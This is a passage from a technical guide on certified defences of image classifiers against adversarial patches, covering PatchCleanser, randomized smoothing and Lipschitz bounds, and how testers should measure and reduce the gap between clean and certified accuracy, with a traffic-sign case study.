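Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each number with an interval. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.01, a pixel at 0.50 becomes the interval from 0.49 to 0.51. It then carries the intervals through the network one layer at a time. To find the highest possible value of 2u − 3v, for example, it takes the highest u and the lowest v. At the end, every label has an interval of possible scores, and the image gets a certificate if the right label's lowest score is above every other label's highest.

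These intervals always contain the true range, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two inputs as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so a network usually needs special training before its intervals are narrow enough to prove anything. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that convex relaxation, a related technique, typically gives tighter bounds, but that both methods take too much time and memory for complex networks or high-resolution images.

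Chiang and colleagues adapted interval bounds to patches by letting every pixel under the patch range from 0 to 1 and repeating the calculation for each position. Their method certified more MNIST digits than derandomized smoothing did, but on CIFAR-10 it reached only 47.8% clean accuracy, and it was too slow for ImageNet.

Exact verification avoids the loose bounds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of certified networks, requires a complete verifier to produce a counterexample whenever a permitted change could alter the answer, so one that finishes returns either a proof or a working attack.

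Exact verification is difficult because there can be too many cases to check. Most networks contain ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. When the attacker's changes could make a unit's input either positive or negative, an exact method may have to consider both possibilities, and 30 such units already give about a billion combinations. Interval bounds, PatchCleanser, PatchGuard and both vote conditions avoid checking every combination by being incomplete.

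### The randomized-smoothing radius

Levine and Feizi's method takes its name from randomized smoothing, which makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label the classifier gives most often. Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change smaller than

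R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Here the size of a change is its Euclidean length: square the change to every colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

In practice the defender usually sets the runner-up's probability, p_B, to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, as *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains. The formula then reduces to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the leading label, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If p_A is 0.5 or less, there is no certificate.

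A radius of 0.64 is small. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, a change of length √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover even a one-pixel patch. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image alters each value by less than half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which uses one batch of noisy copies to pick the leading label and another to find a lower bound on its probability at a chosen confidence. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and the sample size limits the radius. If the network gives the leading label to all 1,000 copies in the second batch, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least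 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With the same result on 100,000 copies, the radius would be 1.91.

Levine and Feizi avoid this loss because there are few enough strips to classify them all. On CIFAR-10, classifying every strip instead of a random sample raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that their formula is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. Tightness doesn't make the method complete, because the probabilities leave out almost everything about the network, and a proof that used more of that information might certify a larger radius.

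### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A network can also have a limit on its sensitivity built in. If its scores never change by more than L times the length of the change to the input, L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. When the leading label's score is M above the runner-up's, no change shorter than

M / (L × √2)

can alter the answer. The defender gets this certificate from a single run, with no sampling.

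A large lead guarantees little unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 eliminated it. The other network, built to have L = 1, had a guaranteed radius of 0.24.

This line of work recently reached ImageNet scale. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with one to two billion parameters. For a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, their best model had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. A second model, trained for a radius of 1, had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. Making the radius about seven times as large lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and nearly halved certified accuracy.

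Brau and colleagues list two open problems. The first is that the attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The second is that the theorems assume exact real numbers, while computers round. The paper describes a formal check of one certifier's reference code that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program reported 98.42% of MNIST test digits as certified at a radius within which adversarial examples existed.

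### Two ways of paying

The first loss in a voting defence is in clean accuracy, because each vote is based on so little of the image. A 19-pixel strip shows 8.5% of it. Salman and colleagues' larger transformer scored 81.8% on ImageNet without a defence and 69.3% as a strip-voting defence, a loss of 12.5 points before any attack. PatchCleanser lost only 0.9 points, because its classifier still received most of the image. Its main loss came from the 21.8% of images that it classified correctly but could not certify.

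Wider strips make each vote more accurate, but the patch touches more of them. When Salman and colleagues widened the strips from 19 to 37 pixels, the lead required for certification rose from 100 votes to 136. Clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, while certified accuracy against a 2% patch barely changed, from 38.3% to 38.2%. Most buyers would prefer the wider strips, even though the certification gap grew by 4 points.

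The gap can also mislead in the other direction. BagCert's gap on ImageNet is 22.4 points, almost the same as PatchCleanser's, but its clean accuracy is only 45.3%, and it certifies 22.9% of images compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. A defence that classifies fewer images correctly has fewer that it can fail to certify, so the gap means little without the undefended classifier's accuracy for comparison.

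Masking also takes more computation than voting needs to, since PatchCleanser runs its classifier at least 36 times on every image. Salman and colleagues' transformer, which skips the blank squares, took about 33 times as long as the undefended network when it classified every strip. Classifying only every tenth strip reduced this to about 3.4 times as long and lowered certified accuracy by 1.4 points. BagCert needs only one run per image, and Metzen and Yatsura used it to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in about seven minutes.

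## How to measure the gap

Xiang and colleagues measured a certification gap of 3 points for PatchCleanser on one set of photographs and 22 points on another, with the same patch size and the same type of classifier. The gap depends on the test images, the list of labels and the threat model as well as the defence, so a tester has to choose all of these before measuring it.

### Four steps

The procedure is:

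1. Fix the size, shape and number of patches the attacker may use.
2. Measure the accuracy of the undefended classifier on a labelled test set.
3. Install the defence and measure its clean accuracy on the same images.
4. Run the certification check on the same images and count those that pass with the right label.

An evaluation should specify the patch first because the defence depends on it. PatchCleanser needs larger masks for a larger patch, and even its clean accuracy on ImageNet falls slightly, from 84.1% for a 1% patch to 83.8% for a 3% patch. Carlini and colleagues give the more basic reason that, without a threat model, nobody can say what result would prove a defence's claim wrong.

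Benchmarks give the patch size in pixels, but a real attacker's sticker is measured in centimetres. Suppose a road sign 60 cm wide fills the whole width of a 224-pixel image. A guarantee against 32-pixel patches then covers stickers up to 8.6 cm wide, so it doesn't cover a 10 cm sticker, which is 37 pixels wide. If the sign fills only half the width, the same sticker is 19 pixels wide and the guarantee covers it. The tester should therefore work out the patch size from the closest view the system will use. The attacker can also tilt the sticker by 45 degrees, and it then fits only inside an upright square at least 1.41 times as wide. In the close view, the 32-pixel guarantee therefore covers a sticker tilted this way only if it is no more than about 6 cm wide.

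Steps 2 and 3 show how much accuracy the defence loses on ordinary images, which may have little to do with the gap. Xiang and colleagues tried PatchCleanser with three classifiers on ImageNet. The defence lowered each classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 to 0.9 points, but the gap ranged from 21.8 points for a vision transformer to 28.6 points for a ResNet. A tester who stopped after step 3 would see almost no difference in how the classifiers responded to the defence.

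### The certified share of correct answers

The gap is easier to interpret next to a second figure, the share of the defended model's correct answers that have a certificate:

certified share = certified accuracy / clean accuracy.

For PatchCleanser on ImageNet this is 62.1/83.9, or 74%. For PatchGuard it is 26.0/54.6, or 48%.

Defences with similar gaps can certify different shares of their correct answers. On ImageNet, BagCert's gap is almost the same as PatchCleanser's, but BagCert certifies only about half of its correct answers. A buyer can read this share as the chance that a correct answer on a test image comes with a proof.

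*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k Predictions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes PatchGuard's 48% and describes the other 52% as open for attack, although some of those images may be robust and only lack a proof.

A small gap and a high certified share do not by themselves show that a classifier is accurate. Consider a classifier that answers "stop sign" to every image. No patch can change its answer. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its clean and certified accuracy are both 10%, so its gap is zero and its certified share is 100%. Testers should therefore always publish the accuracies themselves, including that of the undefended model.

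### How much of the gap an attacker can use

Accuracy under attack is an optional fifth measurement that can show how much of the gap is real vulnerability. Xiang and colleagues took 1,000 random ImageNet images and searched for patches that fooled the undefended vision transformer. With 100 search steps at one random location per image, PatchCleanser classified 77.2% of the patched images correctly. With 200 steps at each of ten locations, it classified 69.9% correctly, while the undefended model got every image wrong. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on these images was 63.6%.

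PatchCleanser's worst-case accuracy on the sample was between 63.6%, its certified accuracy, and 69.9%, its accuracy under the stronger attack. If its clean accuracy there was close to the usual 84%, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was about 20 points, and the attack accounts for about 14 of them. Most of the gap on ImageNet would then be a real loss of accuracy under attack, and a tighter proof could recover at most about 6 points. An attack designed specifically against PatchCleanser might lower that limit.

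### Figures from 2022 and from 2026

The first four rows of the table come from Xiang and colleagues' 2022 evaluation. The rest come from Zhou and colleagues' comparison, published with MRCert in 2026. That comparison includes PatchCURE and VOT, a voting defence from *CrossCert*. All figures are for certified recovery against one square patch. Patch widths are for images 224 pixels wide, except in the 2022 row for CIFAR-10.

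| Published | Defence | Test set | Patch | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Gap (points) | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PatchCleanser | ImageNette | 32 px (2%) | 99.6 | 96.4 | 3.2 | 97% |
| 2022 | PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 32 px (2%) | 83.9 | 62.1 | 21.8 | 74% |
| 2022 | PatchCleanser | CIFAR-10 | 5 px of 32 (2.4%) | 98.7 | 89.1 | 9.6 | 90% |
| 2022 | PatchGuard | ImageNet | 32 px (2%) | 54.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 | 48% |
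| 2026 | PatchCURE | ImageNet | 16 px (0.5%) | 81.6 | 63.5 | 18.1 | 78% |
| 2026 | PatchCURE | ImageNet | 32 px (2%) | 81.4 | 53.4 | 28.0 | 66% |
| 2026 | VOT | ImageNet | 16 px (0.5%) | 71.4 | 50.9 | 20.5 | 71% |
| 2026 | VOT | ImageNet | 32 px (2%) | 71.4 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 58% |
| 2026 | PatchCURE | ImageNette | 32 px (2%) | 99.4 | 93.7 | 5.7 | 94% |
| 2026 | VOT | ImageNette | 32 px (2%) | 96.2 | 87.6 | 8.6 | 91% |
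| 2026 | PatchCURE | CIFAR-10 | 32 px (2%) | 98.2 | 80.9 | 17.3 | 82% |
| 2026 | VOT | CIFAR-10 | 32 px (2%) | 89.3 | 68.6 | 20.7 | 77% |

In the 2026 comparison, PatchCURE certified 53.4% of ImageNet images against a 32-pixel patch. That is 8.7 points lower than PatchCleanser's 2022 result, even though PatchCleanser is a special case of PatchCURE.

The likely explanation is speed. *PatchCURE* reports that the strongest earlier defences need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model, and it offers a range of settings that give up some accuracy to reduce this. According to the paper, the most robust setting matches the best earlier defences, and the fastest runs about as quickly as an undefended model. Zhou and colleagues used a version with restricted receptive fields, which is part of how PatchCURE saves time. PatchCURE is therefore a family of defences, and a certified accuracy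 for it means little unless the setting is also reported.

### Why ten classes can be easier than a thousand

ImageNette contains ten of ImageNet's thousand classes, so the photographs in both datasets are of the same kind and size. With the same patch and the same type of classifier, PatchCleanser's gap is 3.2 points on ImageNette and 21.8 on ImageNet.

ImageNette's ten labels include church, golf ball and chain saw. Almost any visible part of one of these objects rules out the other nine labels, so the classifier can still be right when much of the picture is hidden. Many ImageNet labels differ from another label only in a detail. The classifier can use that detail in an ordinary photograph, but the certification check applies masks all over the picture, and one mask that hides the detail is enough to prevent certification.

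PatchCleanser's results for individual classes fit this explanation. It certified 4% of the photographs of Appenzellers, a Swiss breed with several close relatives among ImageNet's other classes, but 100% of the photographs of African hunting dogs, whose blotched coats look unlike anything in the other classes.

The number of classes matters mainly because a longer list is likely to contain more classes that look alike. PatchCleanser's gap is 9.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.5 on CIFAR-100, which has similarly small images but a hundred classes instead of ten. But the gap can also be large with few classes. On SVHN, which has only the ten digits from photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy was 97.8% and certified accuracy 71.7%, a gap of 26.1 points. Covering the left side of an 8 can make it look like a 3. On Flowers-102, which has 102 kinds of flower, the gap was only 1.6 points, with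 99.6% clean accuracy and 98.0% certified. A flower's colour and petal shape are usually visible in several parts of the image.

A small gap on ImageNette is therefore poor evidence that a sign reader will have a small gap, even if the sign reader has only ten labels. The tester needs images and labels from the intended use, and should report certified accuracy for each class. An average of 62% can include a class at 4%, and the attacker may be able to choose a sign from that class for the sticker.

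### Larger patches, other shapes and more of them

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls steadily as the patch grows:

- 66.4% for a patch covering 1% of the image
- 62.1% for 2%
- 59.0% for 3%
- 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide, which covers 8%
- 20.5% for a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers 25%

The masks grow with the patch. With six positions along each side, the mask formula gives a width of 90 pixels for the 64-pixel patch and 130 pixels for the 112-pixel patch. Two masks can then hide up to 32% of the picture for the smaller patch and 65% for the larger one. Perhaps surprisingly, the classifier still passes every check on a fifth of the images with the larger patch.

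Clean accuracy barely reflects this decline. It is still above 80% when PatchCleanser is configured for a 112-pixel patch, so the gap is about 60 points. A user who saw only ordinary images would notice little difference between this defence and one with a gap of 22 points.

A defender who isn't sure of the patch size should prepare for a larger one, but this lowers certified accuracy. In the same figures, preparing for a patch of 64 pixels when the attacker's patch is only 32 lowers it from 62.1% to 46.1%.

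Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success rate against the attacker's budget until the attack always succeeds. The equivalent for a certified defence is to plot certified accuracy against patch size until accuracy reaches zero. A seller then can't report only the patch size at which a product looks best, and a buyer who later finds that real stickers are larger can look up the certified accuracy for that size.

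The shape and number of patches can matter as much as their size. On the sample of 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 18.4 points lower against any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image than against a 1% square, and 22.4 points lower against two such squares. Allowing rectangles raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4%, while the gap between clean and certified accuracy grew from 16.0 to 35.6 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy rose because the extra masks make the defence less likely to accept a disagreeing label that is wrong on an ordinary image.

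Easy classes soften this effect too. On 500 ImageNette images, allowing any rectangle lowered certified accuracy only from 96.6% to 91.8%.

### Figures that do not belong in the same column

Comparing accuracy figures can mislead, even when each is correct, if they are for different patch sizes. On ImageNet, PatchCURE's 53.4% is only 2.5 points above VOT's 50.9%, but PatchCURE's figure is for a 32-pixel patch and VOT's is for a 16-pixel patch. At equal patch sizes, PatchCURE is ahead by 12 or 13 points.

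Giving patch size as a percentage of the image can hide a similar mismatch. A 2% patch could completely cover a distant sign in a photograph of a whole street, but only a small part of the sign in a close crop. The tester should state what the image shows as well as how much of it the patch covers.

Results for different types of guarantee need separate columns. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems Beyond Consistent Samples* (2025) reports a defence whose certified accuracy is only 0.5 to 5.8 points below clean accuracy on three datasets, but its certificates guarantee detection, which is easier to prove than recovery. The clean accuracy is also that of the undefended base model, so the difference isn't a certification gap in the sense used here. It is likewise easier to guarantee that the right label will stay on a short list of answers than that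 it will come first.

Some certified accuracy figures can't be compared with others because they lack the necessary proof. Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask has 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy against a 2% patch on ImageNet, a gap of only 9.0 points, but their theorems don't show that its voting rule returns the right label.

CertMask's own tests give another reason to doubt its certified accuracy. Against a 3% patch, that accuracy was 74.0% when six masks hid each possible patch and 78.6% when only one did. With a single round of voting, one covering mask should be harder to certify, because the attacker can influence every other vote. The higher figure suggests that the certification check mostly measures how well the classifier classifies clean images with masks on them, rather than whether the vote would survive an attack.

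### How many images are enough

Certified accuracy on a test set is an estimate of certified accuracy on similar images, and a small test set gives a rough one. If a share p of n randomly chosen images have a certificate, an approximate 95% interval extends on each side of p by

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For their best traffic-sign result, Saxena and colleagues certified 60.0% of 2,000 images drawn from a test set of 12,630. With p = 0.60 and n = 2,000, the square root is √(0.24/2,000), or 0.011, and the margin is 0.021, so the interval runs from 57.9% to 62.1%.

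Halving the margin takes four times as many images. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% of a sample of 500 images, with a margin of 4.2 points, and 62.2% of a sample of 5,000, with a margin of 1.3 points. The larger sample came closer to the 62.1% in their main evaluation. On the sample of 500, they also certified 49.8% for rectangles and 45.8% for two patches. Each of these figures has a margin of about 4.4 points, so the difference between them could easily be chance if they came from separate samples.

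The gap has its own margin of error, which is smaller if the tester measures both accuracies on the same images. The gap is then the percentage of images that the model classifies correctly but that aren't certified, so the same formula applies. If clean accuracy is 80% and certified accuracy is 60% on the same 2,000 images, the gap is 20 points with a margin of 1.8 points. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of 2,000 images, the margin would be 2.8 points because the sampling errors of both would affect the gap.

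Results for single classes are much less certain. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images of each class, so "4% of Appenzellers" means two images. The formula above is unreliable for such small counts, but an exact calculation gives an interval of about 0.5% to 14%. For a class with all 50 images certified, the interval is 93% to 100%. The difference between the best and worst classes is real, but the order of classes with similar scores is mostly due to chance.

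The formula also assumes that the images are independent, which successive video frames of the same sign are not. If 2,000 frames show only 200 different signs, and every frame of a sign gives the same result, the tester effectively has 200 images, and the margin at 60% is 6.8 points instead of 2.1.

### How much depends on the training run

The interval accounts for the choice of test images but not the choice of model. A value called the seed determines the random numbers that training starts from, so the same code and data with a different seed give a different network. Clean accuracy usually changes very little between seeds, but certified accuracy may change a lot.

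Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested this on two small tasks, recognising the handwritten digits of MNIST and deciding whether a photograph of the surface of Mars shows frost. For each task they trained ten networks that differed only in the seed, and stopped training each one when it reached a set accuracy, 99.4% for the digits and 84% for the frost. For each of the first 100 test images, they then gave a leading verification program five minutes to prove that no small change to the pixels could alter the network's answer. This threat model lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, so it isn't a patch attack.

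The ten digit networks had nearly identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At the middle of the three limits on the size of the change, their certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart. Because of this variation, the 95% confidence interval for the average is wide even with ten networks, running from about 34% to 75%. The frost networks varied less, with standard deviations between 4.9 and 11.8 points depending on the limit.

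Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvements in certified accuracy that eleven other papers had reported. The biggest was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. An improvement of that size could in principle come from a lucky seed.

There are reasons to think that 28.9 points is near the top of the range. Le and Cao chose limits at which certified accuracy was falling from high to low, where small differences between networks have the largest effect. They also trained the networks in the ordinary way. Methods for raising certified accuracy often train networks to make proofs easier, which may reduce the variation.

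The study doesn't show how much patch defences vary between training runs. PatchCleanser's certificates depend on the labels a classifier gives to masked images, and these labels may be as stable as ordinary accuracy. But an image has to pass all 666 checks, so small differences between networks could add up. Saxena and colleagues trained each of their models once, so the margin of 2.1 points on their result doesn't include this variation. To show that one training method beats another, a researcher needs to train models with several seeds for each.

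Le and Cao object to training many networks and keeping the one with the highest certified accuracy, because this treats luck as improvement. To check whether high scores would carry over to other images, they split their 100 images into two halves. For the digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For the frost images, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. That may partly reflect the small sample, since with 50 images in each half and a spread of only about 6 points between networks, chance can easily reorder them.

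Choosing the best network is reasonable if the tester then measures it on images that were not used to choose it. A buyer receives one network, and an average over other seeds is weak evidence of its performance. The tester should measure the network that the buyer will use, and repeat steps 2 to 4 whenever the supplier retrains it.

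## How to find the cause of a large gap and reduce it

A gap of 30 points could mean that, for 30% of the signs, some sticker would make the classifier misread the sign. It could also mean that no such sticker exists and the proof requires more than safety does. The obvious remedy is a better classifier in the first case and a proof that requires less in the second, so a tester should find out which case applies before trying either.

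### Real failures and missing proofs

The certification gap is the sum of two parts:

gap = (clean accuracy − worst-case accuracy) + (worst-case accuracy − certified accuracy).

The gap between clean and certified accuracy consists of images that an attacker can flip from right to wrong and images that are safe but unproved. An attack on the defended model gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. If accuracy under the attack is u, then at least (clean − u) points of the gap are real failures, and at most (u − certified) points are missing proofs.

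For example, Xiang and colleagues attacked PatchCleanser on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured 93.7% accuracy under their stronger attack and 90.2% certified accuracy. If clean accuracy on those images was close to the usual 98.7%, the gap was about 8.5 points. Successful attacks explain at least about 5 of those points, so at most about 3.5 come from images that PatchCleanser would classify correctly under any allowed attack but couldn't certify.

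The tester has to measure u with the defence installed, because the undefended model's accuracy under attack does not bound the defended model's accuracy. On the ImageNet sample, the undefended transformer's accuracy fell to 0% under attack, while PatchCleanser certified 63.6% of the same images. The undefended model can also be more accurate, as with the road-sign network, which did 2 points better under attack without PatchCleanser.

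A less obvious mistake is to search for patches that fool the undefended model and then test the defended model on them. The patches are all permitted, so the resulting accuracy is a valid upper bound, but it may be far too high because the search did not select for patches that survive masking. Xiang and colleagues made their patches this way, as did Saxena and colleagues. An adaptive attack on the defended model would give a tighter bound.

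For PatchCleanser, the tester can use the certification check to choose where to try such an attack. No attack can succeed on a certified image, so the tester can skip those. For an image that is correct but uncertified, the tester can skip every patch position hidden by a mask that passes all 36 of its checks, since the proof still holds there. At the remaining positions, the patch has to make the classifier give the same wrong label under most of the masks that leave it visible. The search should therefore maximise the classifier's error averaged over the 36 masked copies. The attacks described above maximised the error on the unmasked image, which PatchCleanser never classifies. Masking only multiplies pixels by 0 or 1, so the usual gradient-based search still works, but each step takes about 36 times as much computation.

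### The traffic-sign study

The study by Saxena and colleagues is a good case to diagnose because the gap was almost as large as possible. They trained two networks on 26,640 photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which covers 43 kinds of sign. One was a small network with 0.73 million parameters that takes images 32 pixels wide. The other was a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, that takes images 128 pixels wide. The patch covered 2.4% of the image in both cases, so it was 5 pixels wide on the small images and 20 on the large ones. PatchCleanser's 36 masks were 9 and 38 pixels wide, respectively.

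With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the signs for the small network and 4.8% for the ResNet-50. The small network misclassified at least half of the signs under each of the four central masks, which can hide the digits. A tester can measure the error at each mask position with 36 classifications per image, instead of the 666 needed for a certificate.

To reduce the gap, the researchers trained each network on signs with two masks already in place. For each training image, they picked one mask at random from the 36 that the defence uses. They picked the other from the 16 masks nearest the centre half the time, and from all 36 otherwise. Every sign in this training was masked, so the network had to learn to use whatever the masks left visible. PatchCleanser and its certification check stayed the same, and the guarantee still holds because the proof does not depend on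 how the classifier was trained.

All accuracies in the table below are with PatchCleanser installed. The last two columns split each gap using accuracy under the patches that Saxena and colleagues tried.

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Under patches (%) | Real failures, at least (points) | Missing proofs, at most (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 93.8 | 1.7 | 72.8 | 21.0 | 71.1 |
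| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 96.1 | 4.8 | 74.6 | 21.5 | 69.8 |
| Small network | Mask pairs | 93.2 | 53.5 | 80.9 | 12.3 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Mask pairs | 93.7 | 60.0 | 85.7 | 8.0 | 25.7 |

Certified accuracy rose by more than 50 points for both networks, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points for one and 2.4 for the other. Accuracy under the patches also rose, by 8.1 and 11.1 points, so the training did more than make proofs easier. But the training does not replace PatchCleanser, because without that defence the small network was less accurate under attack after the new training (70.0%) than after ordinary training (76.1%).

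The study used only 2,000 test images and trained each network only once per setting, although chance is unlikely to explain two gains this large. It tested only digital patches, not photographs of printed stickers.

The attack was also weak. It targeted the undefended network, with 100 search steps at one random location per sign, and the ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 76.6% of the signs correctly without a defence. Xiang and colleagues' attack used the same number of steps and locations and reduced their undefended transformer's accuracy on ImageNet to 1.7%. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because a network with a thousand classes may be easier to fool than a sign classifier. Still, the true worst-case accuracy of the best sign classifier could be well below 85.7%, and many of its 25.7 undecided points could be real failures.

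The average may also hide poor results on the signs that matter most. Signs other than speed limits make up 67% of the 2,000 test images, so the best network could have reached 60.0% certified accuracy without certifying a single speed limit sign. It probably did certify some, since the small network's errors under a central mask largely disappeared after the new training, but Saxena and colleagues don't report how many, which anyone buying a speed limit reader would need to know.

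### When the patch itself can change the digits

The masks in this study are 9 pixels wide and the patch is 5, so a mask may hide a digit that the patch could not. Better training or smaller masks can in principle correct the resulting failure, but no defence can avoid some other failures.

Suppose two photographs are identical except that one shows a 30 sign and the other an 80, and that an attacker's patch is just large enough to cover one stroke of a digit. In a simple typeface, an 8 is a 3 with two extra strokes on the left, one above the other. The attacker can add the upper stroke to the 30 or remove the lower stroke from the 80. Both attacks produce the same image, in which the first digit looks like a 9. A defence has to return one label for this image, and that label will be wrong for at least one of the original signs, so no defence can guarantee recovery for both.

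The argument works for any two images with different labels that differ only inside two patch-sized regions. The attacker changes the first region in one image and the second region in the other, making the images identical, so no defence can recover both labels. This limits every recovery defence and gives PatchCleanser's check a reason to hide two regions of the image. The avoidable part of the gap comes from masks larger than the patch. On the 32-pixel signs, two patches cover at most 5% of the image, while two masks can hide 16%.

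If the digits are 10 pixels tall, each of the two strokes is about 5 pixels tall, the same as the patch. Some of the 30 and 80 signs in the study are therefore probably impossible for any defence to protect, but Saxena and colleagues did not estimate how many. Real photographs of two signs never match exactly, but differences in the lighting or the trees behind a sign do not help in reading its speed limit.

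A tester can roughly estimate how often the masks hide what is needed to read a sign by blanking out pairs of patch-sized squares on clean signs and asking people to read them. If people can't tell a 30 from an 80, more training is unlikely to help, and the system will need a weaker guarantee or a fallback for those signs. If people can read a sign that fails certification, the more likely cause is the training or the mask size.

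### More and smaller masks

Using more masks allows each one to be smaller. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the mask formula gives:

| Masks per side | Masks in total | Mask width (pixels) | Checks per certificate | Most that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 10 | 63% |
| 3 | 9 | 96 | 45 | 37% |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | 666 | 16% |
| 12 | 144 | 48 | 10,440 | 9% |

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with between 4 and 36 masks on 5,000 ImageNet images. Increasing the number of masks from 4 to 36 raised certified accuracy from 44.3% to 62.2% and clean accuracy from 82.7% to 83.8%, so the gap shrank from 38.4 points to 21.6. But the defence took 8.5 times as long, rising from 78.8 milliseconds per image to 672.4. The undefended transformer took 16.7 milliseconds.

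The gain shrinks as the number of masks grows. In a separate set of experiments, Saha and colleagues found that increasing the number of masks from 9 to 36 raised certified accuracy from 55.2% to 61.2%. Increasing it to 144 would reduce the mask width only from 64 pixels to 48, and the masks can never be narrower than the patch. With 144 masks, the first round alone would take about 2.4 seconds on the same hardware.

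These delays matter in a car, which at 50 km/h travels about 1 metre in 78.8 milliseconds and 9 metres in 672.4. Xiang and colleagues suggest classifying the masked copies in parallel on several processors, or running the defence on only some frames of a video. They timed the defence on clean images, which rarely need much of the second round. An attacker who makes the predictions for many masked copies disagree could force up to 666 different classifications, which would take about 11 seconds. Challenger masking avoids most of this extra work but has lower clean accuracy.

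Smaller masks may be more practical for the traffic signs. With 14 masks per side instead of 6, the masks on a 32-pixel image would be 6 pixels wide instead of 9, and two of them could hide at most 7% of the sign instead of 16%. This takes 196 classifications in the first round, but each needs little compute because the network has fewer than a million parameters. The experiment would also help to show how much of the remaining gap comes from oversized masks.

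### Training on masked images

Training happens once, before deployment, so it adds nothing to the time per image. PatchCleanser's default training recipe already includes Cutout, which blanks out two 128-pixel-wide squares at random positions in each 224-pixel training image.

Cutout, which masks parts of the training images, helps most where a small detail separates the classes. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3% and a vision transformer's from 18.4% to 71.7%. On ImageNet, the gains were 11.4 points for the ResNet and only 2.7 for the transformer. Clean accuracy rose slightly in all four cases. A tester who finds a certified accuracy near zero should therefore first check whether the classifier was trained on masked images.

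In the traffic-sign study, Saxena and colleagues compared their method with PatchCleanser on an ordinarily trained network, without the Cutout step. Their results therefore show that a traffic-sign classifier needs masked training, but not that training with the defence's own mask pairs works better than training with random squares.

Saha and colleagues tested almost exactly that on ImageNet, with a 3% patch. A transformer reached 58.3% when trained on random pairs of the defence's masks and 58.1% when trained with Cutout. A ResNet reached 50.3% with the mask pairs and 50.9% with Cutout. Choosing central masks more often may help with signs, where the important details are in the middle, but Saxena and colleagues did not test this separately.

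What did help was choosing the worst masks for each image. Saha and colleagues' method, Greedy Cutout, works as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks to a training image and find the one that gives the classifier the highest error.
2. Keep that mask in place, try the others as a second mask, and again find the one that gives the highest error.
3. Train the classifier on the image with both masks.

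On an 80 sign, the first mask would probably cover the digits and the second whatever helpful detail remained. Finding the worst pair of masks exactly would take 666 classifications per training image, while the greedy search takes 71 and a faster version takes 26. The faster version tries nine large masks first, and then only the four small masks that together cover the worst large one.

For a transformer on ImageNet with a 3% patch, the faster version raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%. The gap shrank by 5.3 points, but 1.1 of those points came from the drop in clean accuracy. With a 1% patch, certified accuracy rose by only 0.4 points while clean accuracy fell by 1.4, a tradeoff most users would reject.

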